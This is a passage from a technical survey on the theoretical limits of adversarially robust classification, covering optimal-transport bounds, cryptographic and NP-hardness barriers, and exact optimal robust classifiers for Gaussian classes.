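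A guarantee on the error is most useful when the lowest possible error is small. If the lowest error is 5%, a guarantee within a factor of 2 ensures at least 90% robust accuracy, compared with an optimum of 95%, but if the lowest error is 50%, the same guarantee allows an error of 100%.

How closely the optimal robust accuracy can be approximated depends on the number of classes, K. A classifier that always gives the most common label has a robust accuracy of at least 1/K. The method above finds a classifier with at least 2/K of the optimal robust accuracy, which is two thirds for three classes. If the number of classes is unlimited, the conflict graph can be any graph. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee an independent set within a factor of n^(1 − δ) of the largest, for any fixed δ > 0. Keeping a single point comes within a factor of n, so hardly any improvement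 on this is possible in the worst case.

### Optimal transport with many classes

For continuous distributions, optimal transport replaces the list of hyperedges, as it replaced matching for two classes. Let μᵢ be the distribution of the inputs with label i, scaled so that its total is the probability of that label. The attacker turns each μᵢ into a new distribution νᵢ by moving every input at most ε. After that, the best classifier gives each input its most likely label, and its accuracy is the total of the smallest measure λ that is at least as large as every νᵢ everywhere. The randomised ceiling is therefore

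the smallest total of λ, over all λ and all permitted moves with νᵢ ≤ λ for every label i

This is a generalised barycentre problem (a barycentre is a kind of average of several distributions). On the pentagon, λ puts 1/10 on each of the five midpoints, for a total of 1/2. The problem is also close to multimarginal optimal transport, which matches one point from each of several distributions at once instead of from just two. Its dual is the linear program with hyperedges, except that functions on the input space replace the list of values q. It can also handle attackers who face a penalty that grows with distance instead of a fixed limit.

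*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) gives two ways to compute the ceiling and tests them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One is a linear program, and the other is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a small entropy term that favours spread-out plans. The best plan then has a simple product form with one set of factors for each class, and the algorithm adjusts one set at a time until the totals are correct. The answer is approximate, and Dai and colleagues note that it converges to the true value only as the entropy term shrinks to zero. Both methods leave out interactions between many classes, which García Trillos and colleagues describe as harmless. That fits the image results above but does not hold for every distribution, since on the prism at ε = 1.2 leaving out triples raises the ceiling from 33% to 50%.

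Column generation, a general technique for very large linear programs, avoids choosing a cut-off in advance. It first solves the program with pairs only, then repeatedly looks for a hyperedge whose values add up to more than 1, adds it, and solves again. When no such hyperedge exists, the solution is exact, even though most hyperedges were never added. The hard part is then the search for violated hyperedges, which can take a long time when there are many classes.

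Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log of the probability given to the true label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends the transport formulation to this and other convex losses. For a list of points, the constraints on q stay the same, and only the objective changes:

lowest robust cross-entropy = the smallest value of −Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

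Optimisation researchers call this a fair packing problem, because the logarithm heavily penalises a solution that gives any point a value near 0. In the barycentre version, a penalty based on relative entropy replaces the hard constraint νᵢ ≤ λ.

Suppose three points have different labels and probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one input lies in all three of their balls. Accuracy is highest at q = (1, 0, 0), which always gives the first label and is right half the time. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), where it is 1.03. Drawing answers from these probabilities gives a robust accuracy of only 38%, while always choosing the most likely label gives 50%. The 50% accuracy ceiling alone gives a weaker lower bound on the cross-entropy. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log q is at least −log of the average of q, so the cross-entropy is at least −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

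## Other computational barriers to robust classification

The NP-hardness theorem concerns one task, which is finding the best labelling of a distribution that comes as a list of points. Researchers also call three other tasks in robust classification hard, and each starts from different information:

| Task | Given | Wanted | Assumption behind the hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best labelling | Every labelled point with its probability, and ε | The labelling with the highest robust accuracy | P ≠ NP (three or more labels) |
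| Running a robust classifier | A short, fast program that draws examples | A fast program that labels attacked inputs correctly | One-way permutations exist |
| Learning a robust classifier | Random examples from an unknown distribution | A fast program that labels attacked inputs correctly | One-way functions exist, or something weaker |
| Checking robustness | A classifier, an input and ε | Whether the label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball | P ≠ NP |

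A function f is one-way if a fast program can compute it but no fast program can reverse it on random inputs. Much of cryptography depends on such functions. If P = NP, they cannot exist, because a fast program can check whether a proposed x is correct by computing f(x). Assuming that one-way functions exist is therefore at least as strong as assuming P ≠ NP.

### Robust classifiers that are too slow to run

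Many distributions, such as that of a random 300-bit string, have a short description but too many points to list. For such a distribution, the accuracy ceiling may be high while every classifier that reaches it takes exponential time to label a single input.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, construct a two-class task of this kind. The inputs are strings of bits, and the attacker may flip a limited number of them. The construction has three ingredients:

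- A one-way permutation f, which is a one-way function that rearranges the strings of n bits, so that every string is f(x) for exactly one x.
- A hard-core bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x, although no fast program that sees only f(x) can guess it noticeably better than a coin toss.
- An error-correcting code, which turns n + 1 bits into a longer string of m bits, with m proportional to n. A fast decoder recovers the original bits even if someone flips any m/8 of the m bits.

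A small example of f is 2ˣ mod 11, which rearranges the numbers from 1 to 10. Here f(8) = 3, because 2⁸ = 256 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. Getting from 3 back to 8 takes at most ten tries, but cryptographers assume that no fast program on an ordinary computer can recover x when 11 is replaced by a prime with hundreds of digits. Under that assumption, one hard-core bit is whether x lies in the upper half of its range, so b(8) = 1.

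To draw an example:

1. Choose x at random, and choose the label y, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin.
2. Let c be b(x) if y = 0, and the opposite bit if y = 1.
3. Encode f(x) and c together as m bits.
4. Put y itself in front.

In the small example with x = 8, the encoded message is (3, 1) for label 0 and (3, 0) for label 1.

A classifier can solve the ordinary task by reading only the first bit. A slow classifier can also be perfectly robust against an attacker who flips up to m/8 bits. It ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to recover f(x) and c, searches up to 2ⁿ strings to find x, and answers 0 if c = b(x) and 1 otherwise.

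No fast classifier can do this, even if the attacker may change only the first bit. The attacker always sets that bit to 0. Suppose a fast classifier were right on 60% of the resulting inputs. A fast program could then guess b(x) from f(x) with the same success. It would choose c at random, encode f(x) and c, put a 0 in front, and run the classifier. If the classifier output 0, the program would guess that b(x) = c, and otherwise it would guess the opposite. The program's input to the classifier has the same distribution as an attacked input, and its guess is right whenever the classifier is. This contradicts the definition of a hard-core bit. Every fast classifier therefore has a robust accuracy of at most about 50%, although the accuracy ceiling is 100%.

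This is consistent with the fast matching method for two classes, because matching takes polynomial time in the length of the list, and here the list has 2ⁿ⁺¹ points. No two points with different labels conflict, so the nearest-point rule is perfectly robust, but it has to search a list of exponential length.

Degwekar and colleagues also give a version that needs no unproved assumption. It replaces f(x) and b(x) with x and g(x), where g is a function that no fast program can predict. Such functions exist because there are far more functions than fast programs. However, drawing examples also becomes slow, because the sampler has to compute g. With a one-way permutation, the sampler avoids having to reverse f by choosing x first.

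Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, give a shorter example. One class consists of random n-bit strings, and the other of n-bit strings that a pseudorandom generator produces from n/2 random bits. The generator has so few possible outputs that a random string almost always differs from all of them in more than a tenth of its bits. A slow classifier that searches for the nearest output can therefore tolerate flips in about a twentieth of the bits. No fast classifier does better than guessing, even without an attacker, so the example shows a gap between ordinary and robust classification only if one adds a bit that reveals the label.

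### Learning a robust classifier from examples

A learner that sees only random examples from an unknown distribution may lack the data to find a robust classifier, or it may have enough data but too little time. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) shows that data need not be the obstacle, although for Gaussian classes robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning. Suppose a set of N classifiers contains a robust one for every distribution the learner might face. Testing them all on a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to find one that is nearly as robust, but the testing takes exponential time if N is exponential.

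For one family of distributions, a broad class of algorithms provably cannot learn a robust classifier efficiently. The inputs are lists of d numbers, and in most directions both classes follow the same Gaussian distribution. In a few hidden directions, each class clusters around its own set of values, weighted so that the averages, variances and many higher moments still match the Gaussian. Anyone who knew these directions could tell the classes apart quickly and robustly. Algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, which include gradient descent but not nearest neighbours, need exponentially many such averages to do so. One extra coordinate, with a small value that depends on the label, makes ordinary classification easy, but the attacker can erase it.

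Bubeck, Lee and colleagues replaced this restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption. They used a pseudorandom generator whose outputs are recognisable to anyone who knows the prime factors of a certain large number, and they state that the factors give a fast classifier that tolerates large perturbations. Degwekar and colleagues dispute this, saying they know how to use the factors only when a constant number of bits has been flipped, by trying every possible set of flips. They link larger numbers of flips to open questions in number theory.

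Their own task avoids the difficulty by reusing the error-correcting code. In the earlier construction, they replace f(x) with x itself and b(x) with Fₖ(x), where F is a pseudorandom function and k is a secret key of n bits. With the key, Fₖ(x) is quick to compute, so a fast classifier can decode the input, compare the two bits and tolerate m/8 flips. Without the key, the values of Fₖ look like coin tosses, so the many values a learner may see in its examples don't help with a new x. Once the attacker has erased the first bit, no fast learner does noticeably better than chance. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist.

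In another of their tasks, the learner can work out the whole distribution and still fail to classify robustly. One class contains all strings of 8n bits that pass certain parity checks, each requiring an even number of ones in a particular set of positions. The other class contains the same strings with every bit flipped. With enough examples, a learner can find the checks by linear algebra and then generate new examples of both classes.

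The designer of the task has also hidden n sparse checks among the combinations of the known ones. Each sparse check involves an odd number of positions, roughly √n/3. A string from the first class passes them all, and a string from the second fails them all, because flipping an odd number of bits changes the parity. Each position appears in few sparse checks, so an attacker who flips √n bits can change the results of at most a third of them, and a majority vote still gives the right label. But the sparse checks are hard to find. Under the learning parity with noise assumption, a fast program cannot distinguish strings from such a code, after a small number of random flips, from completely random strings. Every fast learner therefore does no better than guessing against an attacker who flips bits at random.

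A related task uses a random code with no hidden checks and more noise. If the attacker can flip 10% of the 8n bits, the figure in the paper's overview, a robust classifier exists but is too slow to run, and the hardness argument still applies. The formal theorem lets the attacker flip up to a quarter of the bits, which is too many for a robust classifier to exist. In a random code of that size, every string differs from some string of the other class in only about 29.5% of its bits, so once the attacker can flip 15%, no classifier, however slow, can exceed 50% accuracy under attack.

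### How little the hardness of learning needs

Gourdeau and colleagues prove hardness from a weaker assumption, that some family of yes-or-no rules on strings of bits is hard to learn even without an attacker. They repeat each bit 2k + 1 times and add the label as a final bit. An attacker who flips k bits cannot change any majority vote, so a robust classifier exists. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last bit, but a robust learner cannot rely on that bit because the attacker can flip it. To label a new input of the original problem, one can repeat its bits, add a random final bit and run the robust classifier on the result. A fast robust learner would therefore also solve the original learning problem.

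They also identify failures that more computing time would not fix. Suppose the first two bits of every example are equal, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. The two rules agree on all the data but disagree when an attacker flips one of these bits. If a classifier has to match the true rule throughout the perturbation ball, no amount of data or computing time is enough. Robust learning can also fail on less contrived distributions. For uniformly random strings of n bits, a rule as simple as "these particular bits are all 1" can be learned robustly from a reasonable number of examples if the attacker flips at most about log n bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than that.

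### When the classifier must have a given form

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, study classifiers that answer + or − according to the sign of a polynomial. For a linear function b·x + c and an ℓ∞ attacker, the worst move shifts every coordinate by ε in the unfavourable direction. A point with label y is therefore robustly correct when

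y(b·x + c) > ε Σᵢ |bᵢ|

If some linear classifier satisfies this on all the examples, linear programming finds one quickly.

For quadratic polynomials, ordinary learning is still easy when a perfect classifier exists, but robust learning is not. Finding the worst move now means maximising a quadratic function over a box, which is NP-hard. A learner might still avoid this difficulty by finding another quadratic that is easier to check, so Awasthi and colleagues build a set of about n² labelled points on which any robust quadratic classifier has to be close to a given one. If NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, no fast learner can always find a robust quadratic classifier when one exists, or even one with a robust error below 1/4.

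Fast learning is possible at a smaller perturbation size. When some quadratic classifier has no robust error at ε, a known fast algorithm finds one with low robust error at a perturbation size smaller than ε by a factor of order √log n. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, every fast learner requires a reduction in perturbation size by a factor that grows as some power of log n.

### Would natural data be this hard?

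Most of these tasks have a secret built into them, which raises the question of whether classifying photographs could be hard in the same way. Degwekar and colleagues prove a partial converse. If some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 90%, but a single fast attack limits every fast learner to 60% or less, then one-way functions exist. This is because the attacked examples of the two classes have very different distributions that no fast program can reliably tell apart, and a one-way function can be built from such a pair. The researchers would find it very surprising if image classification produced cryptography, and suggest that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is probably a fast way to learn it. However, the theorem requires one attack that works against every fast learner, and the proof does not extend to attacks that adapt to the classifier, as real ones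 do.

### Checking a given classifier

Even with a finished classifier in hand, it can be hard to tell whether it is robust at one input. For a neural network, this follows from 3-SAT. Take a formula with m clauses and give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each clause, let s be the sum of xᵢ for every condition "xᵢ is true" and 1 − xᵢ for every condition "xᵢ is false". One layer of standard units, which output max(0, t), can compute the score

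Σ min(1, s) over the clauses − m × Σᵢ (distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1)

Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers this score, and at rounded inputs the score is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. The network outputs + when the score exceeds m − 1/2. At the point where every input is 1/2, it outputs −, and it is robust there to ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to ε = 1/2 exactly when no assignment satisfies all the clauses. For quadratic classifiers, Awasthi and colleagues give a fast approximate check that either finds an input with a different label at a distance of order ε√log n or proves that there is none within ε.

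### Which barriers remain when the distribution is known

The difficulty of robust classification depends on how the distribution is given. If it is given as a complete list of points, finding the best labelling is still NP-hard for three or more labels, but running the resulting classifier is fast. The hardness result for quadratic classifiers also still holds, since it already applies to a list of about n² points. But that list has only two labels, so a matching algorithm quickly finds an optimal robust classifier if the classifier need not be quadratic.

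If the distribution comes as a short program instead, the one-way permutation task is as hard as before, because a program for drawing examples doesn't help reverse f. Some barriers to learning disappear, because someone who knows the key of the pseudorandom function, or the hidden directions in the Gaussian task, can run a robust classifier immediately. Knowing the distribution doesn't help in the parity-check task, because the learner could already work out the distribution from examples and the sparse checks are still hidden. It also doesn't help check whether a network's label can change within ε of a given input, since that depends only on the network.

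## Gaussian classes: a formula for the optimum

The conflict graph describes a distribution given as a list of points. A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve or its counterpart in many dimensions, can't be listed this way because its inputs vary continuously. But the optimal robust classifier for two Gaussian classes has a short formula.

Suppose the labels + and − are equally likely. An input of class + is a vector μ plus noise, and an input of class − is −μ plus noise. We can always center the means this way by putting the origin halfway between them. The noise in each of the d coordinates is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so its covariance matrix is σ²I. Let Δ = 2‖μ‖₂ be the distance between the means, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t.

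Only an input's position along the line through the two means helps tell the classes apart. The Bayes classifier predicts + when μ·x > 0, so its boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the means. The signed distance of a + input from this boundary has mean Δ/2 and standard deviation σ, so the Bayes error is Φ(−Δ/(2σ)).

### Shifting the classes towards each other

Suppose the attacker moves every input a distance ε in the direction from its own class's mean to the other's, where ε ≤ Δ/2. The two clouds keep their shape, but their means are now only Δ − 2ε apart. Every classifier's error on the shifted clouds is at least their Bayes error, Φ(−(Δ − 2ε)/(2σ)). An attacker who adapts to the classifier can cause at least as much error, so this is a lower bound on every classifier's robust error.

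The halfway hyperplane attains the bound. It is robustly correct on a + input that lies more than ε inside the + side, because the perturbation ball then does not reach the boundary. A + input fails this test with probability Φ((ε − Δ/2)/σ), and the same holds for − inputs. Since this equals the lower bound,

lowest robust error = Φ((2ε − Δ)/(2σ)) for ε ≤ Δ/2

For Δ = 4 and σ = 1, the values are:

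| ε | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50% |

At ε = Δ/2 the shifted Gaussians coincide, so the lowest possible robust error is 50%. It stays at 50% for larger ε, and a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves it.

Shaeiri and colleagues state the same classifier and error, but they assume the optimal robust classifier has a continuous decision boundary. (Their appendix restates the theorem with the robust error printed in place of the Bayes error.) Their proof treats every point within ε of the boundary as an error, whatever its label, so it needs a well-behaved boundary. Bhagoji and colleagues don't need this assumption, because the shifting argument applies to any classifier whose regions have well-defined probabilities. In terms of their transport theorem, shifting both classes and pairing the inputs that land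 in the same place gives a lowest-cost coupling.

The formula does not depend on the number of coordinates, but the distances between sampled points grow with it, so a ceiling estimated from a sample can be misleading. Take Δ = 4, σ = 1 and 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has. Two random inputs are then about 78 apart, whatever their labels. With ε = 2, points conflict only if they are at most 4 apart, so a sample of any realistic size has no conflicts, and the matching method would give a ceiling of 100% when the true ceiling is 50%.

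### Any covariance and any norm

Bhagoji and colleagues extend the result to any invertible covariance matrix Σ and any attacker whose permitted moves form a closed, convex set that is symmetric about zero. This includes attackers bounded in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. The rest of this section uses a simpler form of the result from *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020).

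The attacker again shifts each class by a fixed amount, − inputs by z and + inputs by −z, with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. The shifted means are μ − z and −(μ − z), and the Bayes error of the shifted pair is Φ(−α), where

α² = (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)

So α is the distance from the midpoint to a shifted mean, measured in units of the noise. The attacker wants the z that makes α as small as possible. This is a convex program, which standard software solves quickly. The optimal robust classifier then answers + when w·x > 0, with

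w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

To see that this classifier attains the bound, let ‖w‖* be the largest value of w·δ over all moves δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The best attack on a linear classifier lowers the score w·x of a + input by ε‖w‖*, so the classifier's robust error is

Φ( (ε‖w‖* − w·μ) / √(wᵀΣw) )

Since z minimises α, no small permitted change to z can reduce α. The derivative of α² with respect to z is −2w, so no permitted move has a larger inner product with w than z does, which means w·z = ε‖w‖*. The numerator is then −w·(μ − z) = −α², and the denominator is α. The robust error is therefore Φ(−α), which equals the lower bound.

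### An ℓ∞ attacker erases the small coordinates

For an ℓ∞ attacker and Σ = I, one can solve the program by hand. The attacker can change each coordinate independently by up to ε, so the best z cancels as much of each coordinate of μ as possible. Any coordinate of μ smaller than ε in absolute value becomes zero, and every other coordinate moves towards zero by ε. This operation is called soft-thresholding. The optimal classifier uses the resulting vector as its weights, so it ignores every coordinate that the attacker can erase.

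For example, let μ = (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.5. The attacker can reduce the last four coordinates of the mean to 0 and the first to 1.5, so the optimal robust classifier uses only the sign of x₁. Its error is Φ(−1.5) = 6.7% under attack and Φ(−2) = 2.3% without an attack. The Bayes classifier uses all five coordinates, and its error is 9.0% under attack and Φ(−√5) = 1.3% without an attack.

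The Bayes classifier's score μ·x averages 5 on + inputs, with 4 coming from the first coordinate and 1 from the four small coordinates combined. The attacker can lower the score by 1 through the first coordinate and by another 1 through the other four. The small coordinates then hurt the classifier because they contribute nothing on average but still add noise to the score.

The table shows what happens to both classifiers as ε grows. The robust optimum is the best classifier for the ε in that row.

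| ε | Bayes classifier, attacked | Robust optimum, attacked | Robust optimum, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 32.7% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 67.3% | 30.9% | 2.3% |

Two problems with the same Bayes error can have very different lowest robust errors. Dan and colleagues compare the mean (6/√d, …, 6/√d) with the mean (6, 0, …, 0). Both have length 6, so the Bayes error is about one in a billion in each case. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 6/√d, no classifier has a robust error below 50% on the first problem. On the second, the lowest robust error is Φ(6/√d − 6), which is still tiny when d is large. Dan and colleagues call 2α the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, since it determines the lowest robust error just as the ordinary ratio determines the Bayes error.

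### When accuracy and robustness conflict

With equal class frequencies, Σ = σ²I and an ℓ2 attacker, the hyperplane halfway between the class means is optimal with or without an attack, so optimizing for robustness does not reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs. More generally, Bhagoji and colleagues note that the same classifier is optimal for every ε when the set of allowed perturbations has the same shape as the noise. When the shapes differ, some features help an ordinary classifier but can be erased by a small perturbation.

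*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives the exact conditions under which the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears for an ℓ∞ attacker and equally likely classes. If the noise is independent across coordinates, all the nonzero coordinates of μ must have the same absolute value, and that value must be at least ε. Real data will hardly ever satisfy this. With correlated noise there are other cases. Suppose two coordinates have noise of variance 1 and correlation ρ, and μ = (1, ρ). The second coordinate then adds no information to the first, so the Bayes classifier ignores it and is also the robust optimum for every ε up to 1.

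For an ℓ2 attacker, the convex program gives a similar condition. The two optima coincide exactly when μ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σμ is a multiple of μ. Otherwise the conflict can be severe. Let μ = (1, 0.2), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The second coordinate is the better feature, since its mean is two standard deviations from zero, but the attacker can cancel it by moving the input only 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the errors are:

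| | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 1.3% | 32.8% |
| Robust optimum | 8.2% | 17.5% |

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that for an ℓ∞ attacker with small ε, the robust optimum's ordinary error exceeds the Bayes classifier's by at most order ε². In the five-coordinate example at ε = 0.5, their bounds on this gap are 0.2 and 2.1 percentage points, and the true gap is 1.0. They conclude that a classifier could in principle be robust and lose almost no accuracy, although trained networks usually lose much more.

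This holds only while ε is small compared with the useful features. Suppose the example has 100 coordinates of 0.5 instead of four. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier then makes about one error in 28 million, and the robust optimum for ε = 0.25 makes fewer than one in ten million. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can erase all 100 small coordinates, and the ordinary error of the robust optimum rises to 2.3%. Under that attack, the Bayes classifier's error is 28.9% and the robust optimum's is 6.7%.

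### Unequal class frequencies

Let the label + have probability π, and let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is positive when + is the rarer label. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* shows that for an ℓ2 attacker with ε < ‖μ‖₂ and σ = 1, an optimal robust classifier answers + when

μ·x × (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) > q/2

At ε = 0 this is the Bayes classifier. As ε grows, the boundary moves towards the rarer class, because the attacker weakens the evidence in x but doesn't change the class frequencies. For example, if the class odds are 4 to 1 and ε is half of ‖μ‖₂, the classifier makes the same predictions as a Bayes classifier for odds of 16 to 1.

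One example in the paper has ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The Bayes boundary is 0.69 from the midpoint and the robust boundary is 1.39 from it, both on the + side. The Bayes classifier has an error of 11.2% without an attacker and 20.8% with one, which is worse than always answering −. The optimal robust classifier has errors of 13.7% and 18.6%, respectively. No classifier minimizes both errors, even though the attacker's moves have the same shape as the noise.

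The paper proves its theorem with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by ε in every direction. The inequality also shows that for any classifier, some linear classifier is at least as good both with and without the attack, so linear classifiers achieve every optimal tradeoff between ordinary and robust error. The optimum also follows from the shifting argument, because the Bayes classifier for the shifted, unequal clouds is linear and its robust error on the original clouds equals its ordinary error on the shifted ones.

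The same reasoning works for any covariance and any norm in the convex program. The classifier keeps w and answers + when w·x > q/2. The paper proves that soft-thresholding is optimal among linear classifiers against ℓ∞ attackers, and Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues state that it is optimal among all classifiers.

They also found that a slight class imbalance can increase the ordinary error of the robust optimum. The Bayes error, by contrast, is highest when the classes are equally frequent, since a more common label is easier to guess. Suppose inputs lie on a line with means ±1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.75. The robust optimum's ordinary error is 15.9% when the classes are equally frequent, 19.1% when they are split 40 to 60, and 10.0% when they are split 10 to 90. A slight imbalance moves the boundary far from the midpoint, so the classifier mislabels many more inputs from the rarer class, and at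 40 to 60 that class is still common enough for these mistakes to raise the total error. When all the nonzero coordinates of μ have the same size and the noise is independent with equal variances, the effect appears once ε exceeds half that size.

### Three classes on a line

The next case adds a third class, with its mean at the origin, on a line between the other two means. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier cuts this line into at most three intervals, one per label. As with two classes, an ℓ2 attacker can move every point out of an interval shorter than 2ε, so the middle interval must be longer than that or disappear.

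*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* finds the best classifier of this interval form, provided that ε is less than half the distance from the middle mean to the nearer outer one. If the middle class is common enough, each boundary is the one that the two-class problem between neighbours would give. With σ = 1, the boundary towards a mean at λ is at

λ/2 + ln(π₀/π₊)/(λ − 2ε)

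where π₀ and π₊ are the probabilities of the middle class and that outer class. If the middle class is too rare, the best interval classifier never gives its label and only separates the outer two.

The switch between these cases is sudden. Let the means be −2, 0 and 2, with σ = 1 and equally likely classes. Up to ε ≈ 0.41, the best boundaries are at −1 and 1. Just above that value, both jump to 0 and the middle class loses its region. At ε = 0.5, keeping the middle class gives a robust error of 41.1%, and dropping it gives 37.8%. However, dropping it raises the ordinary error, measured without an attack, from 21.2% to 34.8%. The jump also means that a slight change in the class frequencies can produce a very different optimal classifier.

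The 2022 version of the paper conjectures that an interval classifier is the best of all classifiers. It proves this when the middle class is rare enough, and also when the comparison is restricted to classifiers that either never give the middle label or keep the two outer regions more than 2ε apart.

The shifting argument proves the first result but cannot prove the whole conjecture, because the middle class has neighbours on both sides and a single shift moves it towards only one of them. The paper gives an example with means −1, 0 and 1, equal frequencies and ε = 0.3. The best interval classifier has a robust error of about 56%, while no shift of the three means by up to ε raises the Bayes error above about 49%. To reach 56%, an attack would have to move different inputs of the same class in different directions.

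### Attackers who change a few coordinates

The convex program does not apply to an ℓ0 attacker, who may change k coordinates, because the allowed perturbations do not form a convex set. Linear classifiers give no protection against this attacker, who can flip the output by changing one coordinate with a nonzero weight by a large enough amount.

A simple remedy is to drop the extreme values before summing. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 1 and every coordinate of μ is 0.02, so that ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and the Bayes error is 2.3%. The classifier discards the k largest and the k smallest coordinates of x and returns the sign of the sum of the rest. An attacker who changes k coordinates can shift this sum by only about the size of the extreme values that enter or leave it. For k = 5, the shift is about 33, while the sum has a mean of about 200 and a standard deviation of about 100, so the robust error is about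 5%.

The attacker can reduce every classifier to guessing once k is of the order of √d. In a single coordinate, the two classes have almost the same distribution, with a total variation distance of 0.016. By changing that coordinate in 0.8% of cases, the attacker can make its distribution the average of the two, whatever the true label. If the attacker does this independently in every coordinate, the altered input contains no information about the label. This changes 80 coordinates on average and hardly ever more than 110, so k = 110, just over 1% of the coordinates, is enough.

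*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) analyses a classifier that first filters out the vulnerable coordinates and then truncates the sum in this way. The paper proves that, when the noise is independent across coordinates, the classifier's robust error approaches the optimum as the number of coordinates grows. This guarantee is weaker than the exact formulas for convex attacks, which hold in every dimension.

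### Gaussian cases without a formula

The formulas above apply only to two classes with the same covariance, or to three classes with means on a line and a classifier of interval form. If the two classes have different covariances, the Bayes boundary is curved, and shifting the classes no longer gives a matching bound.

In one dimension, one can still compute the optimum from Frank's boundary equation, which balances the points gained and lost when a boundary moves. Suppose both classes have mean 0 and equal frequencies, with standard deviations 1 and 3. The Bayes classifier assigns the interval from −1.57 to 1.57 to the narrow class. At ε = 0.5, widening this to the optimal interval, from −2.24 to 2.24, lowers the robust error from 39.7% to 36.0%. None of the work on Gaussian classes described here gives a comparable general formula for higher dimensions.

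If the means of three or more classes do not lie on a line, the optimal robust classifier is hard even to guess. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* conjectures that it is the Bayes classifier when the classes are equally likely and their means form an equilateral triangle or, more generally, a regular polygon. The conjecture sets no limit on ε, but it fails for the triangle once ε exceeds half the distance between two means. Giving every point the same label is then better than dividing the plane into three sectors, as the Bayes classifier does.

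The conjecture fails even earlier for a square. Suppose the four means are at distance 3 from the origin, with σ = 1 and ε = 2, which is less than half the distance between neighbouring means. The Bayes classifier divides the plane into four quarters and has a robust accuracy of 30%. A classifier that never predicts two opposite classes and separates the other two with a straight line reaches 42%. This is the same choice as keeping two opposite corners of a four-point ring in a conflict graph.

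### Learning the means from examples

So far, the means and covariance have been known. If a learner has to estimate them from labelled examples, a robust classifier can require more examples than a standard one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this for Gaussian classes whose means are random.

With σ = 1, each coordinate of μ is a random draw with variance 1/m, where m is proportional to √d. A learner can flip the sign of the examples labelled −, average all the examples, and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For d = 10,000 and m = 50, one example gives an ordinary error of about 2.4%. But the weights are then mostly noise, which an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit in every coordinate. At ε = 0.07, half the typical size of a coordinate of μ, the attacker fools this classifier on practically every input. Averaging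 about 20 examples lowers the robust error to 2.4%.

As Bhagoji and colleagues restate the result, the number of examples needed in this setting lies between constant multiples of ε²d/log d and ε²d. They remove the gap between these bounds by working out exactly how well the best possible learner does. Their formula has a simple reading. Learning from n examples is exactly as hard, on average, as knowing the means when those means are shorter by a factor of

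√( n/(m + n) )

For one example and m = 50, the factor is 0.14. This shortens ‖μ‖₂ from about 14.1 to 1.98, which gives the 2.4% error above. Under the attack with ε = 0.07, soft-thresholding the shortened means shows that the best learner needs 11 or 12 examples, not 20, to reach the same error.

Dan and colleagues treat the means and covariance as fixed but unknown and allow any ℓp attacker with p ≥ 1. Their learner estimates both from the data, solves the convex program with the estimates, and uses the resulting w. If r is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, its robust error exceeds the optimum by at most an amount of order

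e^(−r²/8) × r × d/n

They also prove that no learner can do much better. The excess error shrinks in proportion to d/n, as in ordinary Gaussian classification, so in this setting the attack makes learning harder only by lowering r. For Δ = 4 and σ = 1, an ℓ2 attack with ε = 1 lowers r from 4 to 2 and raises the exponential factor from 0.14 to 0.61, which suggests that the learner needs a few times as many examples to reach the same excess error.

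The plain average that Schmidt and colleagues used does well in their low-noise setting, but with more data it approaches the Bayes classifier, which is not always the robust optimum. On the five-coordinate example with ε = 0.5, its robust error would approach 9.0% as the data grows, while that of Dan and colleagues' learner would approach 6.7%.

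## Binary pixels: the Bernoulli model and MNIST

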